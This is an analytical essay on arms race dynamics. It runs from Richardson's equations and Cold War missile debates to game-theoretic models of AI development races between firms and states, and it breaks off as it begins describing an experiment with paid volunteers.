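The timing of a decision can rule out a possible cause. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks said that R1 showed Trump had been right. Even if he was right, R1 can hardly have been the reason for the decision. Timing is less useful when several possible causes occur together, as they did before McNamara's 1967 speech. In the preceding months, China had tested its first hydrogen bomb, Kosygin had declined to limit missile defences, and an election was approaching.

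Private documents can show what officials hoped to gain from a threat. In 1969 Patrick Buchanan, an adviser to Nixon, proposed that the administration release secret information about Soviet and Chinese forces at the crucial moment of the Senate debate on Safeguard. He wanted to release it even if the vote was already safe, in order to damage Senator Edward Kennedy. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's military assistant, objected to such tactics. The memo is clear evidence of a political motive, but Buchanan also wrote that the information would give Americans "the truth", and an official can exploit a threat while believing in it. McNamara, by contrast, told Johnson privately that the Soviet Union would answer an American shield with more missiles, and later said the same in public, which is good evidence that he meant it. For AI companies, the useful papers would be internal plans that show whether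 managers set release dates and budgets in response to Chinese progress or to progress by American competitors.

A third kind of evidence comes from cases in which the threat receded. The American missile build-up continued after satellites had disproved the missile gap, and work on the atomic bomb continued after Germany had dropped out of the race. Neither case proves that the original fear was insincere, since contracts take years to run out and officials may find a new purpose that is just as genuine. In AI, the test would come if Chinese developers fell far behind. Companies that had been reacting to China could then slow down, while companies racing each other would keep spending.

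Foreign governments cannot wait for such evidence, and they may react to a pretext as if it were a real plan. An observer in Moscow who compared McNamara's assurances about Sentinel with the Joint Chiefs' statements and the construction itself had reason to expect a full anti-Soviet shield. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a few days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance in AI", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

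## Richardson's equations and the evidence for spirals

A government that mistakes a rival's pretext for a real plan may arm against it, and the rival then has a real threat to answer. How much the two then arm depends on how strongly each reacts to the other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe this with equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Scientists know him for his mathematical work on weather. His arms race model reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after his death.

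### The two equations

Let *x* be country A's level of arms and *y* country B's. Richardson supposed that

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is the rate at which A's arms are growing. The first term on the right is A's reaction to B. If *k*, A's reaction coefficient, is 0.8, each unit of B's arms adds 0.8 units a year to A's growth. The second term, fatigue, slows growth because A has to pay for the arms it already has, and *a* sets the strength of this effect. Richardson called the last term, *g*, grievance. It covers motives that do not depend on the size of B's forces, such as ambition or an old territorial quarrel, and it is negative if A feels goodwill. B's equation uses *l*, *b* and *h* in the same roles.

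A greedy state has a large *g* and a frightened one a large *k*. Two countries that had disarmed completely and had no grievances against each other would stay disarmed, because every term would be zero.

To see when a race settles down, suppose A buys one extra unit of arms and keeps it. B's arms stop growing when *by* equals *lx* + *h*, so B ends up with *l*/*b* extra units. A reacts to those in turn and adds *k*/*a* units for each of them. One trip round the loop has turned the original unit into *kl*/*ab* further units. If that number is below 1, each echo is smaller than the last and the race levels off, so the condition for stability is *ab* > *kl*. If it is above 1, the echoes grow and the race has no ceiling. Solving the equations in full gives the same condition. Setting both growth rates to zero gives the levels at which a stable race settles:

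x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

As the reactions get stronger, *ab* − *kl* shrinks towards zero and both levels rise steeply.

An arms race among three countries can be unstable even if any two of them alone would be stable. If each country has a fatigue coefficient of 1 and reacts to each rival with a coefficient of 0.6, any two alone would settle at steady arms levels. With three, each country reacts to two rivals, so its total reaction is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue, and all three keep building.

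### What a wrong estimate does

Two identical countries with *a* = *b* = 1, *g* = *h* = 10 and *k* = *l* = 0.8 would each stop at an arms level of 10 if the other did not exist. When both exist, each settles at 50, so four-fifths of its arms are a reaction to the other.

Suppose each country misjudges the other's forces by a constant percentage. A country that sees 120 weapons where there are 100 reacts as if its coefficient were 20 percent higher, 0.96 instead of 0.8.

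| Error | Effective *k* and *l* | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 20% too low | 0.64, 0.64 | 28 | 28 |
| None | 0.8, 0.8 | 50 | 50 |
| Both 20% too high | 0.96, 0.96 | 250 | 250 |
| Both 30% too high | 1.04, 1.04 | no ceiling | no ceiling |
| Only A, 30% too high | 1.04, 0.8 | 121 | 107 |

If both countries overestimate each other's arsenals by 20 percent, both arsenals become five times as large, and at 25 percent the ceiling disappears. If only A errs, the effect is smaller, and A would have to overestimate by about 56 percent to remove the ceiling. But B, which has counted correctly, still more than doubles its forces, because it is reacting to real weapons that A built as a result of its mistake.

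Errors can make a stable race unstable only if they grow with the rival's arsenal. If each country always overestimates the other's arsenal by 10 weapons, the effect is the same as a larger grievance, and they settle at 90.

It would be hard to tell from a few early years of uncertain intelligence estimates which kind of race was under way. Starting from nothing, each side has 32 units after five years if both count correctly, 45 if both overestimate by 20 percent, and 55 if both overestimate by 30 percent. After twenty years the figures are 49, 138 and 306. Growth is slowing in the 20 percent case and speeding up in the 30 percent case.

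The model also has no memory, so if both sides corrected their errors, their forces would shrink back to 50. American forces, however, kept growing after the missile gap. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, quotes Richardson as saying that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Later models, including those of AI races, usually let each side consider the rival's likely response when choosing its move.

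### How well the equations fit

Richardson tested the model on the years before 1914, using the military spending of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He simplified by giving both sides the same coefficients. Adding the two equations together then gives

growth of the total = (k − a) × total + (g + h)

so a graph of the yearly increase in spending against its level should be a straight line. He had four points, and they lay so close to a line that he distrusted the result. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes his conclusion that foreign politics had then been somewhere between "the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man".

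The line crossed zero growth at £194 million. Richardson thought that below that level, goodwill between the alliances would have outweighed the effect of their arms, and spending would have fallen. The four countries spent £199 million in 1909, so by his reasoning a cut of about 2.5 percent could have started a decline. Richardson suggested that slightly lower spending might have averted the war. Few historians would accept that, and four data points are very little evidence for it.

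A deeper weakness of the test is that it adds the two alliances' spending together, so it cannot show that either reacted to the other. Smith points out that spending would also have grown exponentially if each country's arms industry had been driving that country's budget, or if both sides had been arming against a third. Britain, which was not one of Richardson's four countries, provides better evidence of a reaction. It aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two combined, which tied its shipbuilding directly to that of other countries.

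Economists and political scientists later estimated the equations for many other pairs of rivals. They had to choose a measure of arms (spending, spending as a share of national income, or number of weapons), an exchange rate, and how long a reaction should take, and the results often depended on these choices. Last year's military budget predicts this year's very well, which leaves little for the rival's budget to explain. Even a good estimate of *a* is ambiguous, because the same number could represent fatigue, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a government moves towards a target.

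Some of the best results came from India and Pakistan. Their military spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted a stable action-reaction pattern fairly well, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. According to Nioutsikos, research on Greece and Turkey has reached a stalemate because the motives that would make two simultaneous build-ups a race are so hard to capture. Smith reports that most surveys of this work find only limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations.

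That is a poor result for the model, but it does not show that rivals ignore each other. A reaction coefficient may not stay constant long enough to measure. In 1962, Kennedy and McNamara disagreed about how much to build against the same Soviet force, so their choices would have given the United States two different values of *k*.

Colin Gray (1982) argued in *Understanding the Arms Race* that researchers often looked for reactions in the wrong place. He thought the superpowers did react to each other, but mostly at the level of whole budgets and very specific tactical threats, and much less in their major weapons programmes. Soviet forces followed five-year plans, so the Soviet Union could hardly answer each American programme as it appeared. A large change in American spending would eventually show up in Soviet spending, but a reaction with no fixed delay is almost impossible to disprove.

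### Wohlstetter on costs and budgets

Albert Wohlstetter, who used 51 predictions to show that American officials underestimated Soviet forces in the 1960s, also attacked the reasoning behind the spiral theory. He argued that even if a government overestimates its rival, it still has to decide whether a response is worth the money.

Wohlstetter's example was a 1958 study by the National Planning Association, which imagined each superpower trying to build enough missiles to destroy the other's. The Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West might then need half a million to destroy those. Wohlstetter pointed out that half a million missiles would have cost more than the American national product. A government would have found better uses for the money long before it built that many.

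In Richardson's fatigue term, the thousandth missile adds as much burden as the first. Suppose each additional missile is slightly more burdensome than the last, which can be modeled by subtracting 0.001*x*² from A's growth and 0.001*y*² from B's. In the earlier example, two countries that both overestimate by 30 percent now stop at about 122 rather than growing without limit, and two that count correctly stop at about 41. So Wohlstetter was right that rising costs prevent an endless spiral, but misperception can still triple what both sides build.

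He even argued that overestimating a threat can discourage a response. McNamara's case against a heavy missile defence, that the Soviet Union could overwhelm it, would have been even stronger if he had expected a larger Soviet force. In the early 1950s, an underestimate encouraged a response, when the United States started a huge programme of air defences against bombers. The studies behind it assumed that Soviet intercontinental missiles would not matter until the late 1960s. If officials had expected them sooner, the programme might have looked futile.

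These cases show that *k* can be negative for some weapons, which Richardson's model does not allow. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the missile defence treaty, gave a Soviet example in a comment printed with Wohlstetter's *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*. He thought the Soviet Union had tested one interceptor against both aircraft and missiles, but gave up on using it against missiles once it saw that American multiple warheads would overwhelm the system. If he was right, the United States helped prevent a Soviet missile defence by reacting to the prospect of one.

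Wohlstetter also objected that there had been no spiral to explain. In 1974 dollars, the American budget for strategic forces exceeded $19 billion in three peak years between 1956 and 1961. By 1974 it had fallen to $6.77 billion, a decline of about 8 percent a year since 1961. The total explosive power of the strategic arsenal in 1972 was about two-fifths of its peak. Meanwhile, Soviet strategic spending rose steadily, roughly in line with the Soviet economy. Wohlstetter thought it absurd to call this a race when the two sides were moving in different directions.

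He suspected that people had missed the decline because they noticed new weapons but not retirements. Between the mid-1950s and the early 1970s, the United States scrapped nearly 1,500 medium bombers and most of its air defences. He added that better technology often let a government do the same job with fewer weapons. Huntington had already suggested in *Arms Races*, an influential 1958 essay, that competition in weapon quality might be the most desirable kind for the superpowers.

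The budget figures refute the view, held by several writers of the time, that American strategic spending was accelerating. They are weaker evidence about the threat to the Soviet Union. The number of American offensive warheads rose by about half between the late 1950s and 1972, although the average warhead had less than a quarter of its former power. Wohlstetter himself described an enormous improvement in accuracy over the same period, and an accurate warhead needs less power to destroy a silo. A Soviet planner could reasonably have felt less safe in 1974 than in 1961, even though American strategic spending had fallen by two-thirds.

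Halperin and the arms control advocate Jeremy Stone replied that Wohlstetter had refuted a view few analysts held, that the United States always overestimated. They also accused him of selecting his evidence, because he counted Soviet missiles but left out the exaggerated forecasts of Soviet missile defences and Chinese missiles that officials had used to justify American programmes.

### Warnke's treadmill and Brown's remark

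Paul Warnke, a former Defense Department official, wrote the best-known reply in 1975. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, he did not dispute the figures. He thought competing for nuclear advantage was senseless at any speed, and compared the superpowers to two "apes on a treadmill". Koplow (2021), in *Apes on a Treadmill in Space*, summarizes Warnke's argument that each side copied the other's weapons and denied it any meaningful superiority. Warnke wanted the United States to try restraint and call on the Soviet Union to match it. President Carter later appointed him chief arms negotiator.

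The two men were closer on arms control than their quarrel suggests. Wohlstetter favoured cutting both arsenals to equal, lower totals, as noted in a defence of him that the Arms Control Association also published. They disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would reciprocate American restraint.

Harold Brown's remark that the Soviets built when the United States built, and built when it cut, does not settle the question against Warnke, because in Richardson's equations a rival can respond to a cut by building more slowly. With the earlier coefficients, if the United States has 50 units of arms and the Soviet Union has 20, Soviet forces grow by 30 units a year. If the United States cuts to 40, they still grow, but by 22 units a year. Americans would see the Soviets building in both cases, and might miss that their own cut had slowed the Soviet programme by more than a quarter.

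A stronger version of the remark appears in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Engineer Memoirs*: "When we cut, they built even more." If American cuts made the Soviets build faster, the reaction coefficient would be negative, and restraint would be counterproductive. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that this is true in some cases, and cites American restraint in nuclear testing as a step that Russia did not reciprocate. But a rival that does not reciprocate may only be indifferent. Showing that restraint made it build more would require knowing how much it would have built otherwise.

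Some numbers in the oral history are awkward for Warnke. The United States stopped at about 1,000 intercontinental missiles and 40 missile submarines, while the Soviet Union went on to about 1,600 missiles and 62 submarines. A country that only wanted to catch up might have stopped sooner. But by then the United States was putting several warheads on each missile, so its own buildup had not really stopped.

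Brown saw the fact that Soviet building did not depend on American restraint as a reason to seek a binding limit, not as a case against arms control. In 1978, in a *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*, he said that both the current military balance and the trends in it concerned him. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secretary of Defense Harold Brown* (2017), Carter's administration reversed the decline in defence spending during Brown's time in office and began the build-up that most people associate with Reagan. In January 1980, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Brown tells Congress why US needs new arms, and SALT* reported, he told Congress that the Soviet military effort was about 50 percent larger than the American one but still defended SALT II, a treaty limiting bombers and missile launchers.

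### Do arms races lead to war?

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that great armaments "lead inevitably to war", and Richardson took the idea seriously. But Richardson's equations do not include a decision to fight. He assumed that runaway growth in arms would end in war, and a critic replied that bankruptcy was the more natural ending. Richardson also found that historians mentioned arms races for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

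The political scientist Michael Wallace published the most provocative statistics in 1979, when he took 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965 and calculated whether the two sides had been in an arms race beforehand. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

Other researchers could not reproduce Wallace's results, and they objected to how he counted cases. He split large wars into pairs of opponents and treated each pair as an independent case, so the First World War alone supplied several. In 1983 Paul Diehl re-examined the question with a simpler measure of military build-ups. He found that only 25 percent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that about 77 percent of the wars had no mutual build-up before them.

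Both studies looked only at disputes, so they could not test whether arms races deter. If a build-up frightens a rival out of starting a dispute, that case is missing from the data. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals are racing and 100 are not. Ten of the racing pairs have a dispute, and five of those disputes become wars. Forty of the other pairs have a dispute, and eight become wars. Someone who studied only the disputes would find that half of the racing pairs' disputes led to war, compared with a fifth of the other pairs'. They would conclude that races are dangerous, even though the racing pairs fought five wars and the other pairs fought eight.

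Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, designed their study to avoid this. They began with pairs of states that saw each other as strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, and identified arms races among them whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals that raced had more disputes than those that didn't, and were more likely to go to war. This is much better evidence than Wallace's, and it counts against the idea that a mutual build-up keeps the peace.

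It is less clear that the races caused the wars. Two countries that want the same province have a reason to arm and to fight, and they might have fought without racing. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model that treats the outbreak of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate steps, but no such model can account for every hidden cause. This worry is serious because *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* found that races are most likely where rivals compete over something they value highly, which is also where one would expect wars.

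A country that arms alone may get a different result from two that arm together. Benmelech and Monteiro found that even a sharp increase in military spending deters attack only modestly, which makes a large build-up an expensive way to gain safety. Some deterrence when one side arms is still compatible with greater danger when the other side follows. There is also some evidence that nuclear weapons weaken the link between arms races and war, as the superpowers' record would suggest.

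None of these studies quite tests Richardson's belief that the dangerous races were the unstable ones, in which growth keeps speeding up. He thought a fast race could still be safe if it was slowing down. Most later researchers have measured how fast military spending was rising, not whether the rise was accelerating.

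## Models of AI races in which rivals watch each other's progress

Developers in models of AI races think ahead, unlike the countries in Richardson's equations. Each developer may lose the race, and haste by any of them may cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the winner. Seeing a rival's progress can make such a disaster more or less likely, depending on what the developers see and whether they can still respond to it.

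### The curse of too much information

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) introduced the model that many later ones extend. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

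A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. An enmity of 0.4 means that a team considers a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021). At an enmity of 1, it considers them equally bad.

The model's predictions come from its equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own safety level alone. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. These effects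 balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). Two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) with *μ* = 1 would choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50 percent chance of disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability, a runner-up that trails the leader by Δ can overtake only by accepting a safety level Δ below the leader's level, *s*. The runner-up would get *s* − Δ by overtaking and (1 − *e*)*s* by losing, where *e* is the enmity between teams. To make overtaking not worthwhile, the leader has to lower its own safety to Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader lowers its safety to 0.1 and wins the race with a 90 percent chance of disaster.

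If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble. The formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
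| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition, which is why Armstrong and colleagues wrote of "the curse of too much information". In 2013 they thought AI research was close to this condition because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that constantly test their models can hardly return to it, so their practical choice is between keeping capabilities secret and sharing them. Sharing is less safe in the second row of the table and safer in the third.

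With secrecy, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. With openness, even a very strong winner is reckless if the runner-up is close behind. As capability comes to matter more relative to corner-cutting (as *μ* grows), the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. Secrecy is therefore safer when *μ* is large.

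Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three conditions. Bova and colleagues studied whether firms could lower it by all pledging to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If firms pledge half, and regard the causes receiving the money as 20 percent as bad as a disaster, their formula implies that an enmity of 0.9 has the same effect as one of 0.5 without the pledge. A leader ahead by 0.25 then raises its safety level from 0.28 to 0.5. They also found that firms that later learn each other's capabilities rarely have reason to abandon the pledge.

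### When a small lead does not decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to two states and gave the weaker one a chance of winning. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

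exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

The parameter *m* represents decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is 60.

Openness leads rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. These sharp cuts depend on decisiveness, because a state has little reason to run a greater risk of disaster for a slightly higher score unless that score will reliably win. In one example, with capabilities up to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6. The difference can be small, though. If the stronger side always wins, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 percent for these values under either secrecy or openness.

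Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and was spending heavily and in secret. If AI develops in the same way, sharing information about capabilities may become more dangerous as developers learn which methods work.

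Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases that are less convincing than the mathematics. They contrast the space race, in which Sputnik publicly revealed a close competitor, with South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which set off no race. But they classify South Africa as only slightly behind a capable leader, although it built six bombs when the superpowers had thousands. They also suggest that the United States might not have built so many missiles in the late 1950s if Khrushchev had backed up his boasts about Soviet missiles. That is doubtful, because the United States sped up when the Soviet Union proved its ability with Sputnik.

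### Laggards who can wait

A state that sees it is behind may prefer to keep learning instead of deploying a dangerous technology at once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) allows for this with a model in which two states observe each other's knowledge in every period and each decides whether to deploy now or wait. Knowledge has three levels, and a state that reaches the highest can deploy with no risk of disaster. Below that level, the most powerful version a state can build is also the most dangerous. A disaster reduces each side's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces a state's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

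In Armstrong's model, a close race between teams that know each other's capabilities is the most dangerous kind. Stafford and colleagues, however, found that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A state level with its rival can be somewhat cautious, because it has a fair chance of winning with a version of the technology it understands well. A state that is behind will probably lose if it waits for such a version. If it hates losing and a cruder version has a decent chance of success, it gambles on that version, and the risk falls if it catches up. If it minds losing less, or could hardly win even by gambling, it waits, and the risk rises as it catches up.

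Two governments that see the same gap might therefore need opposite policies. The effect of spying is hard to predict for the same reason. Stolen secrets could help a desperate laggard catch up and become more cautious, or make a hopeless laggard strong enough to gamble.

Safety research can make a disaster more likely in this model. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version if each use carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. Below about 17 percent, both use it throughout the race. Research that lowered the chance from 21 to 16 percent would thus raise the overall risk of disaster, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. Further reductions below 17 percent do lower the overall risk, because both states are already taking the largest risks they can.

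### When pacing pays

Pacing means holding AI development to a speed that safety work can match, and racing means developing at full speed. In September 2026, the month Amodei called for a slowdown, Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two profit-seeking firms would pace without a government forcing them to. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

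Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past development. The frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutions, rises at a fixed rate, *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms share a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A firm can pause, but the danger lasts until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

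Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate *α*, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at the smaller rate *β*. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both pace along the threshold, they advance at speed *g*, so profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*). With a discount rate of *r*, starting from equal capabilities on the threshold, the two futures are worth

pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

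racing: 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

for each unit of current profit. Here *λ* is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual, possibly rising one. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

If *α* − *β* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5, racing adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the growth rate of profits. To cancel that gain, the effective hazard of losing everything has to be at least 0.05 per unit of time.

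If the unit of time is a year, a constant hazard of 0.05 means a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. At any lower hazard, two firms that cared only about their profits would rather both race than both pace. The threshold is so high because Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would start pacing at a lower hazard.

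Even when both firms would be better off pacing, each may race because it expects the other to. To see this, suppose that *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2. If the hazard is constant above the safety threshold, the possibilities are:

| Effective hazard per year | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? | Chance of disaster within ten years if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Yes | No | Below 39% |
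| 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes | 39% to 78% |
| Above 0.15 | No | Yes | Above 78% |

The upper limit is (1 − *g*)*α*. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth at the full rate *α*, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. It also gets less safety in return, since the danger comes back once the rival passes it and crosses the threshold. Racing therefore remains the best response to a racing rival even at hazards where both firms would prefer to pace together. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout, which is enough to stop it from slowing down alone.

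In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races to catch up, while the leader may wait for it. Once they are level, they pace together. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, waiting would sacrifice growth for a long time while the danger remained, so both firms keep racing. Firms that postpone pacing may therefore lose the chance.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the limits fall from 0.05 to 0.02 and from 0.15 to 0.06. More patient firms also find pacing easier when the hazard grows during a race, since they give more weight to the later, more dangerous years.

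### How a deployment lag undermines pacing

Firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race if either breaks away, but they have to notice when one does. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a deployment lag, *L*, between when a firm has a capability internally and when its rival can observe it. In this version, a new model earns profits and creates risk only once the firm deploys it.

A firm that breaks away can race unobserved for the whole lag and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With a lag of one year and *g* at 0.5, the lead equals half a year of full-speed work. The rival then starts racing at the same speed, so the gap never closes. With the numbers above, this lead keeps the first firm's profits about 10 percent higher than in an equal race, as long as there is no disaster. A longer lag creates a larger permanent lead, so the threat to race in response deters less.

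Pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough that breaking away is worth no more than continuing to pace. With a discount rate of 0.15 and a constant hazard above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

| Effective hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.06 | 1.0 years |
| 0.08 | 3.1 years |
| 0.10 | 5.8 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any lag |

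The lag matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. A firm could then gain by agreeing to reveal its internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator inside the company, because its rival would have less reason to suspect it of racing in secret. How much this would help the United States and China depends on how long their actual lags are.

The assumption that an AI model is harmless until its developer deploys it is questionable. If internal use is dangerous, a firm that races in secret takes on the risk before it earns anything, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rival is also exposed to a danger it cannot see or respond to.

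### A moratorium out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute a claim often made by critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, that each state would gain by continuing whatever the other did. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The harm from a catastrophe is *C*, which can be greater than 1. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy.

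Whether a state gains by racing while its rival pauses depends on the cost of catastrophe, *C*. In a simplified case, suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1), and a state that races is certain to beat one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. A state that races alone gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is worse than pausing together if *C* is above about 2.3. If the winner's advantage is half as large, pausing together is worth 0.75, and racing alone is worse if *C* is above about 0.7.

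A pause is still not guaranteed. In both versions of this case, a state does better to race if its rival races. Roussel and colleagues call this a world of trust, because both states want a joint pause but each fears pausing alone. They also describe three other worlds. In the first, catastrophe would be so harmful that both states pause. In the second, both race because they fear losing. In the third, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it, like the laggards who gamble in Stafford's model.

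Roussel and colleagues also found that states are more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence is achievable. The risk of catastrophe is hard to justify if racing may not bring victory. In the simplified winner-takes-all case, if a state could raise its chance of winning only to 60 percent by racing alone, it would do better to pause once *C* exceeded about 0.1.

They cite growing concern about uncontrolled AI as evidence that a moratorium is becoming more likely. In one poll they cite, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But polls and open letters are indirect evidence of how governments weigh the risk. Progress in AI may also make a moratorium less likely, since it makes superintelligence look more achievable. The model shows that governments might want a joint pause for selfish reasons, but it leaves out how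 each would check that the other had paused.

### Why the models disagree about information

Openness looks dangerous in *Racing to the precipice* and helpful in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, mainly because the rivals observe different things. In the earlier model, a team learns how strong its rivals are and then makes a single decision about safety. It cannot later reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one, so it can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. In the later model, a firm learns whether its rival is still limiting its speed and can respond if the rival stops doing so. This suggests that inspections could help if they confirmed that both sides were keeping to an agreed speed without revealing exactly who was ahead.

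*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) found that even information about a rival's conduct can do harm if it arrives slowly. In this earlier model, a firm that stops developing can never restart, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race cannot go beyond a certain level of capability, because a firm near that level knows that its rival will follow if it stops. If the news arrives slowly, a firm that stops first falls behind for too long, and it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. In one example, this happens if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive.

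In one version of the model, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the two can still stop together at an agreed moment. If it arrives somewhat faster, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm loses little by racing on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and so neither stops. Stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when the average delay falls below about 0.6, because a firm that stops first can then expect a willing rival to follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none if trust is low.

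The results also depend on whether slowing down reduces the danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety eventually catches up if frontier development pauses. *Racing to Ruin* also considers a risk that remains after development stops. In that case, firms care only about the risk that further development would add. A severe but constant risk would not stop them, and a higher background risk would prolong the race because firms would have less of a future to protect. Warnings that AI is already very dangerous could then have the opposite effect to the one Roussel and colleagues expect.

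In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms agree about how dangerous the technology is, but real rivals may disagree. In the example where pacing requires a hazard of at least 0.05, suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.08 and the other believes it is 0.03. The second firm would race even if each could see everything the other was building.

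## Experiments on how people and language models respond to a rival

The developers in these models work out their best response to a rival before they move, but real people may copy the rival, panic or ignore it. To find out which, researchers have paid volunteers to play a simple AI race game, and have since had language models play the same game.

### A race between paid volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them at random. Each person played a company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice and how far each had moved in the race. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last,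 so nobody could plan to speed up at the end. On average, a race would last nine rounds.

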